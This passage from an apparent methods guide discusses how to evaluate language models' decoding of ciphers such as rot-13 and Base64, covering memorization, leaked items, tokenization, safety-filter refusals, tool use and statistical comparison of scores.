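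Some memorized text is nearly impossible to extract from a model. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but they estimated that 100,000 attempts per passage would reproduce only 12.3% of it word for word. Memorized text that is this hard to extract may still help a model in a decoding test. Memorization makes the true plaintext more probable than an ordinary sentence would be, so a partial decoding could be enough for the model to produce it.

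Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared a model trained on certain code with a second model, either an earlier version or a close relative, that was not trained on that code. They gave both models the opening of a function and asked for the rest. An AI agent then ran the original function and both continuations on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as memorized if the first model's version gave the same output as the original on at least 80% of the inputs, the second model's version did not, and the first model's code was worded differently from the original.

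Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met this definition, depending on the model and programming language. In one case, the larger Olmo 3 model reproduced a table of values for particular cities in completely restructured code, while the earlier version made up unrelated values. For that model, a check based on wording missed 92% of the functions whose behaviour the later version reproduced. The comparison is imperfect because the later version had also trained on much other material and may have become better at programming. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing functions with specific rules or constants that a model would not produce through general skill alone.

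The same design could separate the effect of leaked items from the effect of practice at an encoding. Suppose a training stage includes a published set of cipher items, and a model's accuracy on those items rises from 20% to 60% during that stage. On new items from the same generator, it rises from 20% to 50%. The 30-point gain on both sets reflects practice or some more general improvement, and the extra 10 points on the published items reflect memory of those items. Olmo 3's developers publish intermediate versions of the model, so an evaluator could run this comparison without training a model.

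### What a model memorizes from encoded text

A model might not memorize much of a leaked item's answer if it can work the answer out. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on records that contained invented secret codes. They call these codes canaries, but they are different from the markers described above. The model always had to write the code in its answer, and its input contained the code in plain text, in encoded form, or not at all. After training, they hid the code and checked whether the model remembered it from the rest of the record.

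They measured memory by exposure. If the model ranks the true code r-th among n candidates, then

exposure = log₂ n − log₂ r.

With 10,000 possible four-digit codes, exposure is 13.29 if the model ranks the correct code first and about 1 if it ranks that code in the middle. When the input hid the code, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reached a median exposure of 13.29 after each record had appeared 16 times in training. When the input showed the code, the model learned to copy it and remembered almost nothing about it, so the median stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances.

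Encoded codes fell between these extremes. One encoding added the preceding digit to each digit and replaced the last digit of the sum with a fruit. A 9 that follows an 8 gives 17, so it becomes "kiwi", the fruit for 7. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, received each eight-character code four times in a screenshot. The maximum possible exposure in that experiment was 14.29.

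| How the screenshot showed the code | Median exposure |
|---|---|
| Letters and digits shifted by 1 | 1.62 |
| Shifted by 4 | 3.05 |
| Shifted by 4 and reversed | 8.76 |
| Hidden | 14.29 |

Exposure was between 1.2 and 1.9 when the characters were reversed without a shift. The harder a code was to work out from the input, the more the model seems to have learned to recall it from the surrounding text, although Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure difficulty separately.

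If this also holds for ordinary training, leaked answers are most dangerous in the encodings that are hardest for a model, where a correct answer would also be most impressive. The experiments don't test this directly. They measured recall from the rest of the record with the encoded code removed, whereas a decoding test always shows the encoded string. They also used fine-tuning on synthetic secrets, and the researchers make no claims about other kinds of training.

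Schwarzschild and colleagues also replaced the code in the input with a new one and left the rest of the record unchanged. A model that still answers with the old code is recalling it from training. After training on visible codes, the gpt-oss model wrote the new code every time, which shows that it was reading the code from the input. An evaluator can run the same test on a published cipher item by changing a few letters of the encoded string and keeping the rest of the prompt.

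### Letter rotations learned from scratch

Researchers can know exactly what is in a model's training data if they create all of it themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch using only strings of letters and two operations. The first operation, R, is rot-13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The second, S, moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

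The models got every problem right when the test used the same combinations of operations as the training data. A model trained only on RR got nothing right on SS, which is hardly surprising, since it had never met S and could not have known what it does. The cases in which the model had seen both operations are more informative:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate steps correct | Answer correct |
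|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |
| SR | RS | 0% | 100% |

Applying rot-13 twice (RR) returns the original string, so the answer to an RR problem is already in the question. The model did the first rotation correctly and then, according to Zhao and colleagues, followed the most similar combination it had been trained on, such as RS.

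The last two rows look like successes if an evaluator marks only the answers. The model applied R and S in the order it had learned, which was wrong, but both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN). Evaluators who combine two rules should therefore choose rules whose order affects the result.

The models generalized just as poorly to other lengths. After training on four-letter strings, they failed on strings of three or five letters and tended to add or drop letters to make the output four letters long.

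Fine-tuning with a 0.015% share of unseen examples repaired the failures on new combinations. If the full set were all 456,976 four-letter strings, that would be about 70 examples. Very few of the test strings would be among them, so a search for leaked items would find almost nothing, even though training on other examples of the task had completely changed the score.

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues report that size made little difference within this range, and that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. This only partly resolves the question of size, since the leading models are probably far larger. The training data also differs in variety. The models trained from scratch saw only a few operations, while a large model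 trains on descriptions of thousands of ways to manipulate text and may learn to combine them.

The paper's theory doesn't settle the matter either. It proves that, with high probability, a model's average error on new problems is at most

training error + 2B × D + a term that shrinks with more training data,

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and D, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems. This is an upper limit, so it allows errors to grow with D but doesn't imply that they must. When the two sets have nothing in common, D is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which rules out nothing. For commercial models, nobody outside the company can estimate D, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. But o1-preview's high score on KOR-Bench's altered ciphers suggests that broad training helps with at least some unfamiliar rules.

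## Tokens, refusals, tools and reasoning time

A score can mislead even when the evaluator has ruled out leaked items and guessing. A model that can decode the text may still fail because its tokens hide the individual letters, because a safety filter blocks the question, or because it gives the right answer in the wrong format. Running a program may let a model pass even if it cannot decode the text itself. A model that reasons at length may score so high on two encodings that the evaluator cannot see any difference between them.

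### Letters inside tokens

A model receives the word "planned" as one or more tokens, which are numbers, rather than as seven letters. It must learn from its training text which letters each token contains, so it might fail on a cipher because it hasn't learned how the tokens are spelled.

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues checked for this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words, each a single token, with spaces between the letters. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of them correctly, and its only mistake was "b e c k e n d" for "backend". GPT-3.5 scored 99.8%, including 17 answers in which it separated the letters with hyphens instead of spaces. The researchers accepted those answers because they were measuring spelling. Without them, GPT-3.5 would have scored 98.1%.

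At 99.9% accuracy per word, GPT-4 would spell every word in a ten-word sentence correctly 99% of the time, so trouble spelling ordinary words can't explain why it decoded only 13% of the unlikely sentences in rot-13. But the model also has to read the ciphertext, and a string like "cynaarq" (the rot-13 form of "planned") probably splits into several tokens that seldom occur together. A stricter control is to have the model spell the encoded strings. If it spells rot-13 strings correctly more often than rot-12 strings, part of any gap in decoding between the two ciphers comes from reading.

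Evaluators can also match items by token count, as McCoy and colleagues did for their likely and unlikely sentences. The match holds only for models with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. McCoy and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as their second model partly because it shares GPT-4's tokenizer, which let them reuse the same sentences.

The rot-13 and rot-12 forms of a sentence may split into different numbers of tokens, so using the same plaintexts for both ciphers doesn't guarantee equal token counts. Encoded items are easy to generate, so an evaluator can make several times as many as the test needs and keep those whose two encoded forms have equal counts. Where exact matching is impossible, the evaluator can include the count in the statistical analysis. McCoy and colleagues did this for their sorting tasks, using the numbers of characters and tokens as predictors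 of whether an answer was correct.

A third option is to put separators into the encoded text, so that "fgnl" becomes "f g n l" and each letter is usually a token of its own. Word boundaries then need another mark, such as a slash. Separators did not improve scores in the check on respelled olympiad puzzles described earlier, but that check used one weak model.

When separators shrink the gap between a model's scores on two ciphers, both scores have to be reported, because the same change in the gap can have different causes. Suppose a model decodes 80% of items in rot-13 and 40% in rot-12, and separators shrink the gap to 5 points. If the scores are now 80% and 75%, awkward tokens were probably lowering the rot-12 score. If they are now 45% and 40%, the separators removed something that helped with rot-13, most likely the recall of whole enciphered words. A model that has memorized "fgnl"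 as "stay" may not recognize it with spaces between its letters.

### Refusals and answers in the wrong format

Safety filters sometimes block encoded text whatever it contains, because people also use encodings to disguise forbidden requests. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, describes sending a harmless rot-13 message in April 2026 that asked the model to call the writer Christopher if it could understand the text. The filters on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 paused the chat and offered to continue it with an older model, Sonnet 4, which then returned a notice that it could not respond. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all read the message and replied with the name.

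Automatic scoring would have given Opus 4.6 a zero for decoding on this item, although the filter stopped the model before it could show whether it could decode. If the software had accepted the offer to switch models, it would have recorded Sonnet 4's response under Opus 4.6's name. The log should therefore include which model replied.

Sweigart also quotes Anthropic's advice that users avoid Base64 strings, hexadecimal sequences and similar text, or explain in the surrounding text how and why they are using it. An evaluator can follow this advice by stating in the prompt that the item belongs to a decoding test. The wording of this statement should be the same in every condition and for every model, since a change of wording can by itself affect accuracy.

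The filters can also affect a test's contents. Besides leaving out three Claude models, *Base64Bench* altered its imitation passwords and keys because realistic ones led to refusals. For example, Amazon's access keys start with AKIA, but the test's versions start with OCTO. The change is sensible, but it removes a familiar prefix that a model might have recalled, so the altered items are slightly harder to pass from memory.

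Each response should go into one of five categories:

- correct
- wrong
- refused, when the model itself declines
- blocked, when a filter stops the prompt or the answer
- unusable, when the answer is unfinished or in the wrong format

Suppose a model gets 54 of 100 items right and 6 wrong, and a filter blocks the other 40. The model was right on 54% of all items and 90% of those it answered. Without the filter, it would have scored between 54% and 94%. The 90% figure is the best estimate only if the filter blocks easy and hard items equally often. That is doubtful, because a filter that reacts to random-looking text will tend to block the strings that are hardest to decode. When comparing two encodings, it is safer to use only the plaintexts that the model answered in both.

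A model that declines everything has no score to report. *A Case Study*, a forum post about a novel with a concealed cipher, describes sessions in which Fable and Claude Opus refused to go beyond the book's cover. It correctly lists both as impossible to evaluate on the full book instead of giving them a zero.

Format errors can lower scores just as much. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) compared several ways of prompting models to decode single words in all 25 shift ciphers. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini got 98.4% right with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, but 24.6% with a prompt that first asked for a problem-solving strategy. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format. Under the strategy prompt, the score also fell as the reasoning setting rose, from 72.2% at low to 31.2% at medium and 24.6% at high. Taken alone, these three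 scores could be mistaken for evidence that reasoning makes a model worse at ciphers.

### Whether the model can run code

Python's standard library includes functions for both Base64 and rot-13, so a model that can run Python only needs to recognize the encoding and know the name of the function. Rot-12 takes a few more lines of code. Correct code decodes the text without error, however long or unlikely the plaintext is, so task frequency and output probability should matter very little once the model has written it. In their 2024 study of OpenAI's o1, McCoy and colleagues suggest running Python code as a possible remedy for these effects.

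The score alone doesn't show whether a model ran code. Accurately copying a long random string is no longer a reliable sign that it did, since some models can copy thousands of random letters almost perfectly without tools. The evaluator should use an interface where tools are off by default, and then check the logs. The evaluator can also ask for the SHA-256 hash of a short random string, with no working shown. A hash is a fixed-length value that takes thousands of small operations to compute, so a correct immediate answer means that a program computed it.

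Asking a model to write code is different from letting it run code. Musawi and Lu gave their models no tools, but one of their prompts asked for a Python function followed by the answer. The model has to work out what the function would return without running it, so writing the function is a form of written reasoning.

The same model may also behave differently in a chat window than through a developer's interface. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 reversed lists of words much better in the chat window, though they did not study the difference systematically. A test report should name the interface as well as the model version.

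Tool access matters even more for harder codes. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* presents CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks based mostly on designs submitted to American encryption-standard competitions. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that have known practical breaks. Finding a weakness in a scheme is a different ability from carrying out thousands of steps without error, which a code tool can do for the model. The results are therefore impressive as cryptanalysis but are not evidence that any of the models could decode a rot-12 sentence unaided.

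### Three answering conditions

Evaluators can test a model on the same items in three conditions, each of which measures something different.

| Condition | What the model may do | What a good score shows | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Write the answer and nothing else | The model has learned the encoding well enough to use it without working | Reasoning tokens, which should be zero, and prompt length |
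| Written reasoning | Write any steps it likes, without tools | The model can carry out the procedure and keep its place | Reasoning setting, token limit and tokens used |
| Tools | Write and run programs | The model can identify the rule and state it exactly | The code and its output |

If a model scores well on an invented encoding with tools but poorly with written reasoning, it understood the rule but could not carry it out reliably. Poor scores in both conditions suggest that it misunderstood the rule. For a common encoding, a good direct score could come from memorized tables or letter swaps, so the direct condition is most informative when the evaluator also runs it on a rare encoding.

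The direct condition can be hard to set up. A model with reasoning switched off can still reason in the comments of a program if it has a code tool. Reasoning can't be switched off in some models, so *Base64Bench* ran GPT-5 at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI's developer interface allowed, then confirmed that no reasoning tokens appeared. A model's name can also be misleading. Sweigart used versions of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models labelled "Instant", but they spent 7 and 21 seconds on reasoning before they replied to the rot-13 message. DeepSeek's model worked in writing, spacing out the ciphertext letter by letter and then decoding each letter in turn.

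Musawi and Lu's December 2024 results for GPT-4o show how much the prompt can matter. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another put no limits on the response. The table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o converted exactly, with encoding and decoding combined.

| Plaintext | Prompt | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English words | Answer only | 64 | 11 | 4 |
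| English words | Free | 82 | 40 | 34 |
| Random words | Answer only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Random words | Free | 16 | 20 | 18 |

Under the free prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the letters one by one when it decoded but gave only the answer when it encoded. At a shift of 6, it correctly decoded 80% of the English texts and correctly encoded none. Some of that difference may arise because encoded text is improbable and hard to guess, but the written steps very likely account for much of it.

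When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it decoded 100% of the English words at the popular shift of 3, 80% at 6 and 68% at 9. On random words it scored 28%, 40% and 32%, so the popular shift no longer had an advantage. Each group had only 25 texts, so the random-word scores come from 7, 10 and 8 successes and can't establish that the shifts were equally easy. But they fit the idea that GPT-4o had a general, error-prone procedure when it wrote out its steps, and that familiarity with shift 3 helped mainly when the plaintext was also familiar.

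### How much a model can do in a direct answer

The best measurements of unwritten reasoning come from mathematics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic. The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to give its answer next.

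Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems when answering directly and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Newer models do much better than older ones when they have to answer directly. On the arithmetic, GPT-4 got 10.5% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2%.

To express this ability in terms of how long the problems take people, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how many minutes each one would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME, an invitational mathematics contest for American high schools. Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes when the prompt stated each problem five times. The figure is rough because the estimates come from a model rather than from timed students, and Greenblatt doubts that estimates below half a minute mean much.

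Stating the problem five times was enough to raise Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Counting from 1 to 300 after the problem had the same effect, and so did a string of dots or 300 words of meaningless Latin. These filler tokens contain no information about the problem, but the model processes each one before it answers, so it can do more computation. Greenblatt estimates that models that benefit from repeating the problem can do tasks about 1.3 times as long (0.4 doublings).

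None of these problems was encoded, and Greenblatt leaves the decoding of novel codes without written steps to future work. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) comes a little closer to testing this, because its tasks include string manipulation. It found that two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, carried out structured calculations while processing filler tokens. When the researchers copied the model's stored internal state at the filler positions from one example into another, the answers changed accordingly.

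The estimate of three to four minutes doesn't transfer to decoding. A competition answer is a single number, so the model must have nearly finished its calculation before it writes anything. A decoded message is long, and the model runs again for each token. If it decodes from left to right, it has to work out only a few letters on each run and can use everything it has already written. This helps explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could decode strings of 130 random characters directly. Reversing the whole text before shifting it would remove part of this advantage, because the model would have to find its place from the far end.

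If only one prompt in an encoded test has a long explanation after the ciphertext, the explanation may act as filler and help the model regardless of its content. The order and length of the prompt should therefore stay the same across conditions. Extra text can also lower scores. On the arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% without filler, 31.8% with counting to 100, and 68.3% with the problem repeated.

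Greenblatt's choice of problems also suggests a check for recall. On some older and better-known contest sets, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without reasoning, and its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. Greenblatt treated this as strong evidence that the sets had leaked and built a new one. For encoded text, length can serve as the measure of difficulty. Direct accuracy should fall as strings get longer, and if it stays high at every length, the model may be recalling the items or running a program.

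### What o1's scores concealed

Written reasoning can bring scores so close to 100% that comparing them is no longer informative. McCoy and colleagues had this problem in their 2024 study of o1, which repeated part of their 2023 work.

The model did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones in all four tasks tested: decoding shift ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, and swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. The effect was therefore not limited to shift ciphers, where the gap described earlier was from 47% to 92%.

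Task frequency seemed at first to make no difference on any of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, but many scores were too high for a difference to show.

McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the original sorting task, the first letter of each word was usually enough to determine the order. In the new one, every word began with i, so the model had to compare at least the second letters. The model now did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. For the ciphers, they used less likely sentences, which revealed the advantage of rot-13 over rot-12 mentioned earlier.

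OpenAI did not show users the model's reasoning, but it reported how many tokens the reasoning took. These counts sometimes differed greatly between tasks on which the model was about equally accurate. The model scored 100% on acronyms from first letters and 99.9% on acronyms from second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. It also used far more for rot-12 than for rot-13, with nearly the same accuracy. For the other three pairs, the counts were almost the same.

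A higher token count means that the model did more work, but the extra work may not come from unfamiliarity. A model may have to spell out more of a word to find its second letter than its first. With rot-12, unlike rot-13, it can also use extra tokens by first shifting in the wrong direction. Adding rot-14 would be useful because it has the same direction problem as rot-12 and the same shortest distance around the alphabet. If rot-12 and rot-14 took equally many tokens and both took more than rot-13, the cause could still be either unfamiliarity or direction. Stating the direction clearly and showing one decoded word would make direction the less likely cause.

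McCoy and colleagues offer two reasons why a model trained to reason might still favour likely text. It generates its reasoning by predicting tokens, which favours probable strings at every step. It may also generate several lines of reasoning and select the one that ends in a plausible sentence. They could not tell these explanations apart in o1 because its reasoning was hidden, but an evaluator who can read the chain of thought could look for cases in which the model decoded the right letters and then discarded the result because it read oddly.

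### Keeping scores away from 100%

Single words have become too easy for this comparison. Chen and colleagues used seven-letter strings from the most probable group that Prabhakar and colleagues had compiled, with 25 for each of the 25 shifts. With the ordinary step-by-step prompt, o3-mini scored 93.6%, 97.4% and 98.4% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. At the high setting, it made only 10 errors in 625 words. Even if all 10 fell on the 22 less common shifts (those other than 1, 3 and 13), it would have decoded 98.2% of the words in those shifts. The same calculation for GPT-4o, which scored 79.5% overall, gives at least 76.7%.

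These models date from early 2025 or before, so a current model that can write out its steps is very unlikely to fail on a short, common word encoded with a shift like rot-8, which GPT-4 couldn't handle in 2023. The strong results of this year's best models on GardenBench's private text tests, which include single-word ciphers with unusual formulas, support this. They don't show that the bias toward common shifts is gone, because o1's bias didn't show on short, likely words either.

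Longer strings are the simplest way to bring scores down. Suppose a model decodes each letter correctly 99.9% of the time in a common cipher and 99.5% of the time in a rare one, with independent errors. The share of strings that it gets entirely right is then:

| Length in letters | Common cipher | Rare cipher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 96.6% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 60.6% | 29.9 |
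| 400 | 67.0% | 13.5% | 53.6 |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | Almost 0% | 13.5 |

A test with 100 seven-letter words would probably miss the difference, while a test with 400-letter strings would almost certainly detect it. At 2,000 letters, the difference shrinks again because the model nearly always fails in the rare cipher. A short trial run at several lengths will show which one best keeps scores away from both 0% and 100%. Long strings also introduce copying and place-keeping errors, so the evaluator should run the copying control at the chosen length.

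Less likely plaintexts lower scores without adding length, as happened with o1. They are useful for testing whether the model guesses, while random letters measure decoding itself more clearly.

Limiting the reasoning also gives an evaluator more errors to compare between shifts. At its low reasoning setting, o3-mini made 40 errors on Chen and colleagues' words, four times as many as at its high setting. But the limit changes what the test measures. A model that needs 3,000 tokens for rot-12 and 1,000 for rot-13 will fail only in rot-12 under a limit of 2,000, even if it would have reached the right answer in both with more tokens. The difference in efficiency is real, but the evaluator should record runs that hit the limit as unfinished, not as decoding errors.

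When a test has to stay easy, for instance to match an older one, token counts can still show a difference between ciphers. The fairest comparison uses only plaintexts that the model decoded correctly in both ciphers, so that long, failed attempts don't inflate one side. It takes the median because a few runs may go on far longer than the rest. It also helps to run the same items with direct answers only. If a model decodes rot-13 without written steps but needs them for rot-12, it uses different methods for the two ciphers, even if its scores with written reasoning are equal.

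## Analysing scores, errors and the model's internals

The way a model's accuracy changes with the shift and the plaintext can show how it decodes, which a single accuracy score can't. In a 2024 study, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out the pattern of scores that each way of decoding would produce, then tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model to see which patterns appeared.

### What each way of decoding predicts

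Every plaintext was a seven-letter string made of two GPT-4 tokens, one of three letters and one of four. The researchers sorted the strings into five groups by the probability GPT-2 assigned them after the words "The word is". The most probable group contained words like "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contained nonsense like "xcbrouw". GPT-4 decoded 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 items.

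| Way of decoding | Accuracy across shifts | Likely words compared with nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Exact symbolic reasoning | 100% at every shift | No difference |
| Noisy reasoning, always counting backward | Falls steadily from 1 to 25 | No difference |
| Noisy reasoning by the shorter route | Falls from 1 to 13, then rises again | No difference |
| Memorization of common shifts | High at 13, lower at 1 and 3, near zero elsewhere | Depends on whether the model memorized letter swaps or whole words |
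| Probabilistic guessing | Depends on how much the model can decode | Much better on likely words |

GPT-4's scores ruled out exact reasoning and had features predicted by the other three explanations. It scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it wrote out one letter per line. Its accuracy fell between shifts of 1 and 12, jumped at 13, and climbed again between 20 and 25. It also did much better on likely words. The other two models followed similar trends.

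However, GPT-4 was nearly perfect at the same task when numbers replaced the letters. In this version, the rot-13 form of "stay" is 5, 6, 13, 11, and the model subtracts 13 from each number (mod 26) to get 18, 19, 0, 24. Most of the few failures were unfinished answers. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the core reasoning ability to decode shift ciphers almost perfectly, but did not reason that way about letters.

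The number version is also easier because the model doesn't have to convert letters to numbers and back. An intermediate prompt gave the position of each letter and asked the model to write out the arithmetic. GPT-4 did better with this prompt than with the letter-by-letter one, but its accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13. The errors therefore probably came less from subtraction than from converting letters or from a tendency to produce familiar words, which wouldn't affect a list of numbers.

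GPT-4 needed to write the decoded letters down. When instructed to work out each letter but write an asterisk instead, it did about as badly as when it answered directly. The content of the worked example mattered much less. Accuracy hardly changed when the example contained random letters, or when the prompt described rot-13 but demonstrated rot-14. GPT-4's ability to decode the cipher evidently came from training, and the example only showed it how to lay out the answer. Musawi and Lu similarly found that 50 solved examples barely helped GPT-4o.

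### The regression and the spike at 13

To separate the influences on GPT-4's accuracy, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. If p is the chance of a correct answer and k is the shift, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × output log probability + b₂ × input log probability + b₃ × shift frequency + b₄ × k + b₅ × min(k, 26 − k).

Each coefficient measures how much the log odds of success change when its predictor rises by one and the others stay the same. The output log probability stands for guessing, the shift's frequency in C4 stands for memorization, and the probability of the enciphered string is a control. k is the number of steps for a model that always goes backward through the alphabet, and the last term is the number of steps by the shorter route.

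Every predictor except the control had a significant effect, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. Those p-values are too small because the regression treats the items as independent. All 500 items at a given shift share the same frequency and number of steps, and there are only 25 shifts. The estimated effect of frequency depends heavily on one of them, rot-13. The effect of output probability is better supported because it draws on 500 different strings. A stricter analysis would fit the curve to the other 24 shifts and measure how far rot-13 lies above it.

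If noisy reasoning were the only factor, the score would be lowest at 13, so the spike there suggests memorization. But decoding rot-13 in the wrong direction also gives the right answer, and GPT-4 did sometimes seem to decode in the wrong direction. Prabhakar and colleagues calculated the shift that GPT-4 had applied to each letter in its written steps for rot-20 to rot-23. The results clustered around the correct shift k, but also around 26 − k, the result of counting k places the wrong way. This mistake lowers accuracy at every shift except 13, so part of the spike may have nothing to do with how common rot-13 is.

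### Right answers after wrong steps

Comparing GPT-4's written steps with its final answers gives better evidence of memorization. The table covers 100 strings per column, and its last two rows are totals.

| | Rot-4, likely words | Rot-13, likely words | Rot-4, nonsense | Rot-13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right, answer right | 19 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
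| Steps wrong, answer right | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |
| Steps wrong, answer wrong | 40 | 29 | 78 | 65 |
| All steps right | 26 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
| Answer right | 53 | 70 | 8 | 26 |

The written steps were no better in rot-13 than in rot-4, and probably somewhat worse, as noisy reasoning predicts. Their quality also depended little on whether the string was a likely word. Rot-13 had an advantage only in the final answer. Confusion about direction can't explain this, because it would show up in the steps. GPT-4 must have had another way to reach the answer in rot-13, presumably by going straight from the coded word, as described earlier.

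Guessing also affected the final answers. When GPT-4's steps were correct in rot-4, its final answer was still wrong for 14 of 21 nonsense strings, but for only 7 of 26 likely words. Prabhakar and colleagues report that, across all shifts, the final answers were generally less accurate than the steps. Three of these four columns are exceptions, and in each of them likely words or a familiar shift could have helped GPT-4 reach the right answer despite faulty steps.

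### Comparing two gaps

An evaluator can study familiarity and guessing together by testing two encodings on two kinds of text. The scores below are invented, with 200 items in each condition.

| | Likely text | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| Common encoding | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Rare encoding | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Gap | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The gap is 0.28 larger on random text. To find the margin of error, the evaluator calculates p(1 − p)/n for each score, adds the results, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. For the difference between the gaps, the sum over all four scores is about 0.0030 and its square root is 0.055, so the 95% interval is 0.28 ± 0.11. The same method gives 0.17 ± 0.06 and 0.45 ± 0.09 for the separate gaps.

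The gap between the encodings was therefore larger on random text, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. A test that used only English would have shown a 17-point difference and missed most of the weakness in the rare encoding.

These scores don't show that the model guesses more when the encoding is rare. Scores on likely text are closer to 100%, which leaves less room for a gap between the encodings. If all the strings have the same length and errors are independent, the average number of errors per string is roughly −ln(accuracy). On likely text, that comes to 0.05 for the common encoding and 0.25 for the rare one. On random text, it comes to 0.22 and 1.05. The rare encoding therefore has nearly five times as many errors on both kinds of text. We would expect these scores if rarity and randomness each multiplied the error rate, even if the model relied on context no more for the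 rare encoding than for the common one.

A regression on log odds would also show no clear difference between the gaps. On that scale, the gap is 1.68 for likely text and 2.01 for random text, a difference of 0.33 with a margin of error of 0.85.

With GPT-4's real scores, the choice of scale has the opposite effect. Rot-13 beat rot-4 by nearly the same margin on likely words (17 points) and nonsense (18 points), but the odds of success in rot-13 were 2.1 times the odds in rot-4 for likely words and 4.0 times for nonsense. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report the results on both.

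These margins of error assume that the items in one condition are unrelated to those in the other. But evaluators usually encode the same plaintexts both ways, and a long or awkward text is harder to decode in either encoding. A paired test takes this into account. Suppose a model decodes 160 of 200 texts in a common encoding and 150 in a rare one. The scores differ by 5 percentage points. If the evaluator treats them as separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is 8 points, so the evaluator can't rule out chance.

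Now suppose that the model got 148 texts right in both encodings, 12 only in the common one, 2 only in the rare one and 38 in neither. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired successes and failures, uses only the 14 texts whose results differed. If the encodings were equally hard, each of these would be as likely to be right in the rare encoding as in the common one. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur only 1.3% of the time, so with this pairing the same scores are good evidence of a difference in difficulty.

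In the four-way example, the likely and random texts are different items, so results can be paired only across encodings. For each text, the evaluator can subtract the result in the rare encoding from the result in the common one, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The evaluator can then compare the average difference for likely texts with the average difference for random texts.

The simple formula for the margin of error also fails when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 200 items right, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which works better at the extremes, runs from 98.1% to 100% for the same score. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Wilson intervals for Gemini 2.5 models on a task that moves every letter one place forward, and adjusts the intervals for items tested in batches.

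With enough items, the two gaps can support the following readings.

| Gap on likely text | Gap on random text | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | One method that works for both encodings, if scores are well away from 0% and 100% |
| Small | Large | Weaker decoding of the rare encoding, which likely text conceals |
| Large | None | Familiarity with particular words in the common encoding, as with recall of whole enciphered words |
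| Large | Large | A better procedure for the common encoding, such as the letter swaps of rot-13 |

The third reading holds only if the random-text scores are well above zero.

### Exact match and edit distance

All the scores so far count an answer as right only if every character is right. Edit distance, a less strict measure, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the answer into the correct text. Dividing it by the length of the correct text gives a character error rate.

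Character error rates can separate models that have the same exact-match score. In Musawi and Lu's tests, both Llama 3.1 models got none of the English texts exactly right at a shift of 3. Under the free prompt, the smaller model had a character error rate of 87% and the larger one 72%. Both rates are high, and some of the agreement with the correct text is accidental, because any two English sentences share some letters in the same order. An evaluator can measure this accidental agreement by scoring each answer against the plaintext of a different item.

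The two measures can even disagree about which condition is harder. The table sets GPT-4o's exact-match scores under the answer-only prompt, given earlier, beside its character error rates:

| Shift | English, exactly right | Random words, exactly right | English, character errors | Random words, character errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 10% | 12% | 31% |
| 6 | 11% | 0% | 44% | 39% |
| 9 | 4% | 2% | 56% | 50% |

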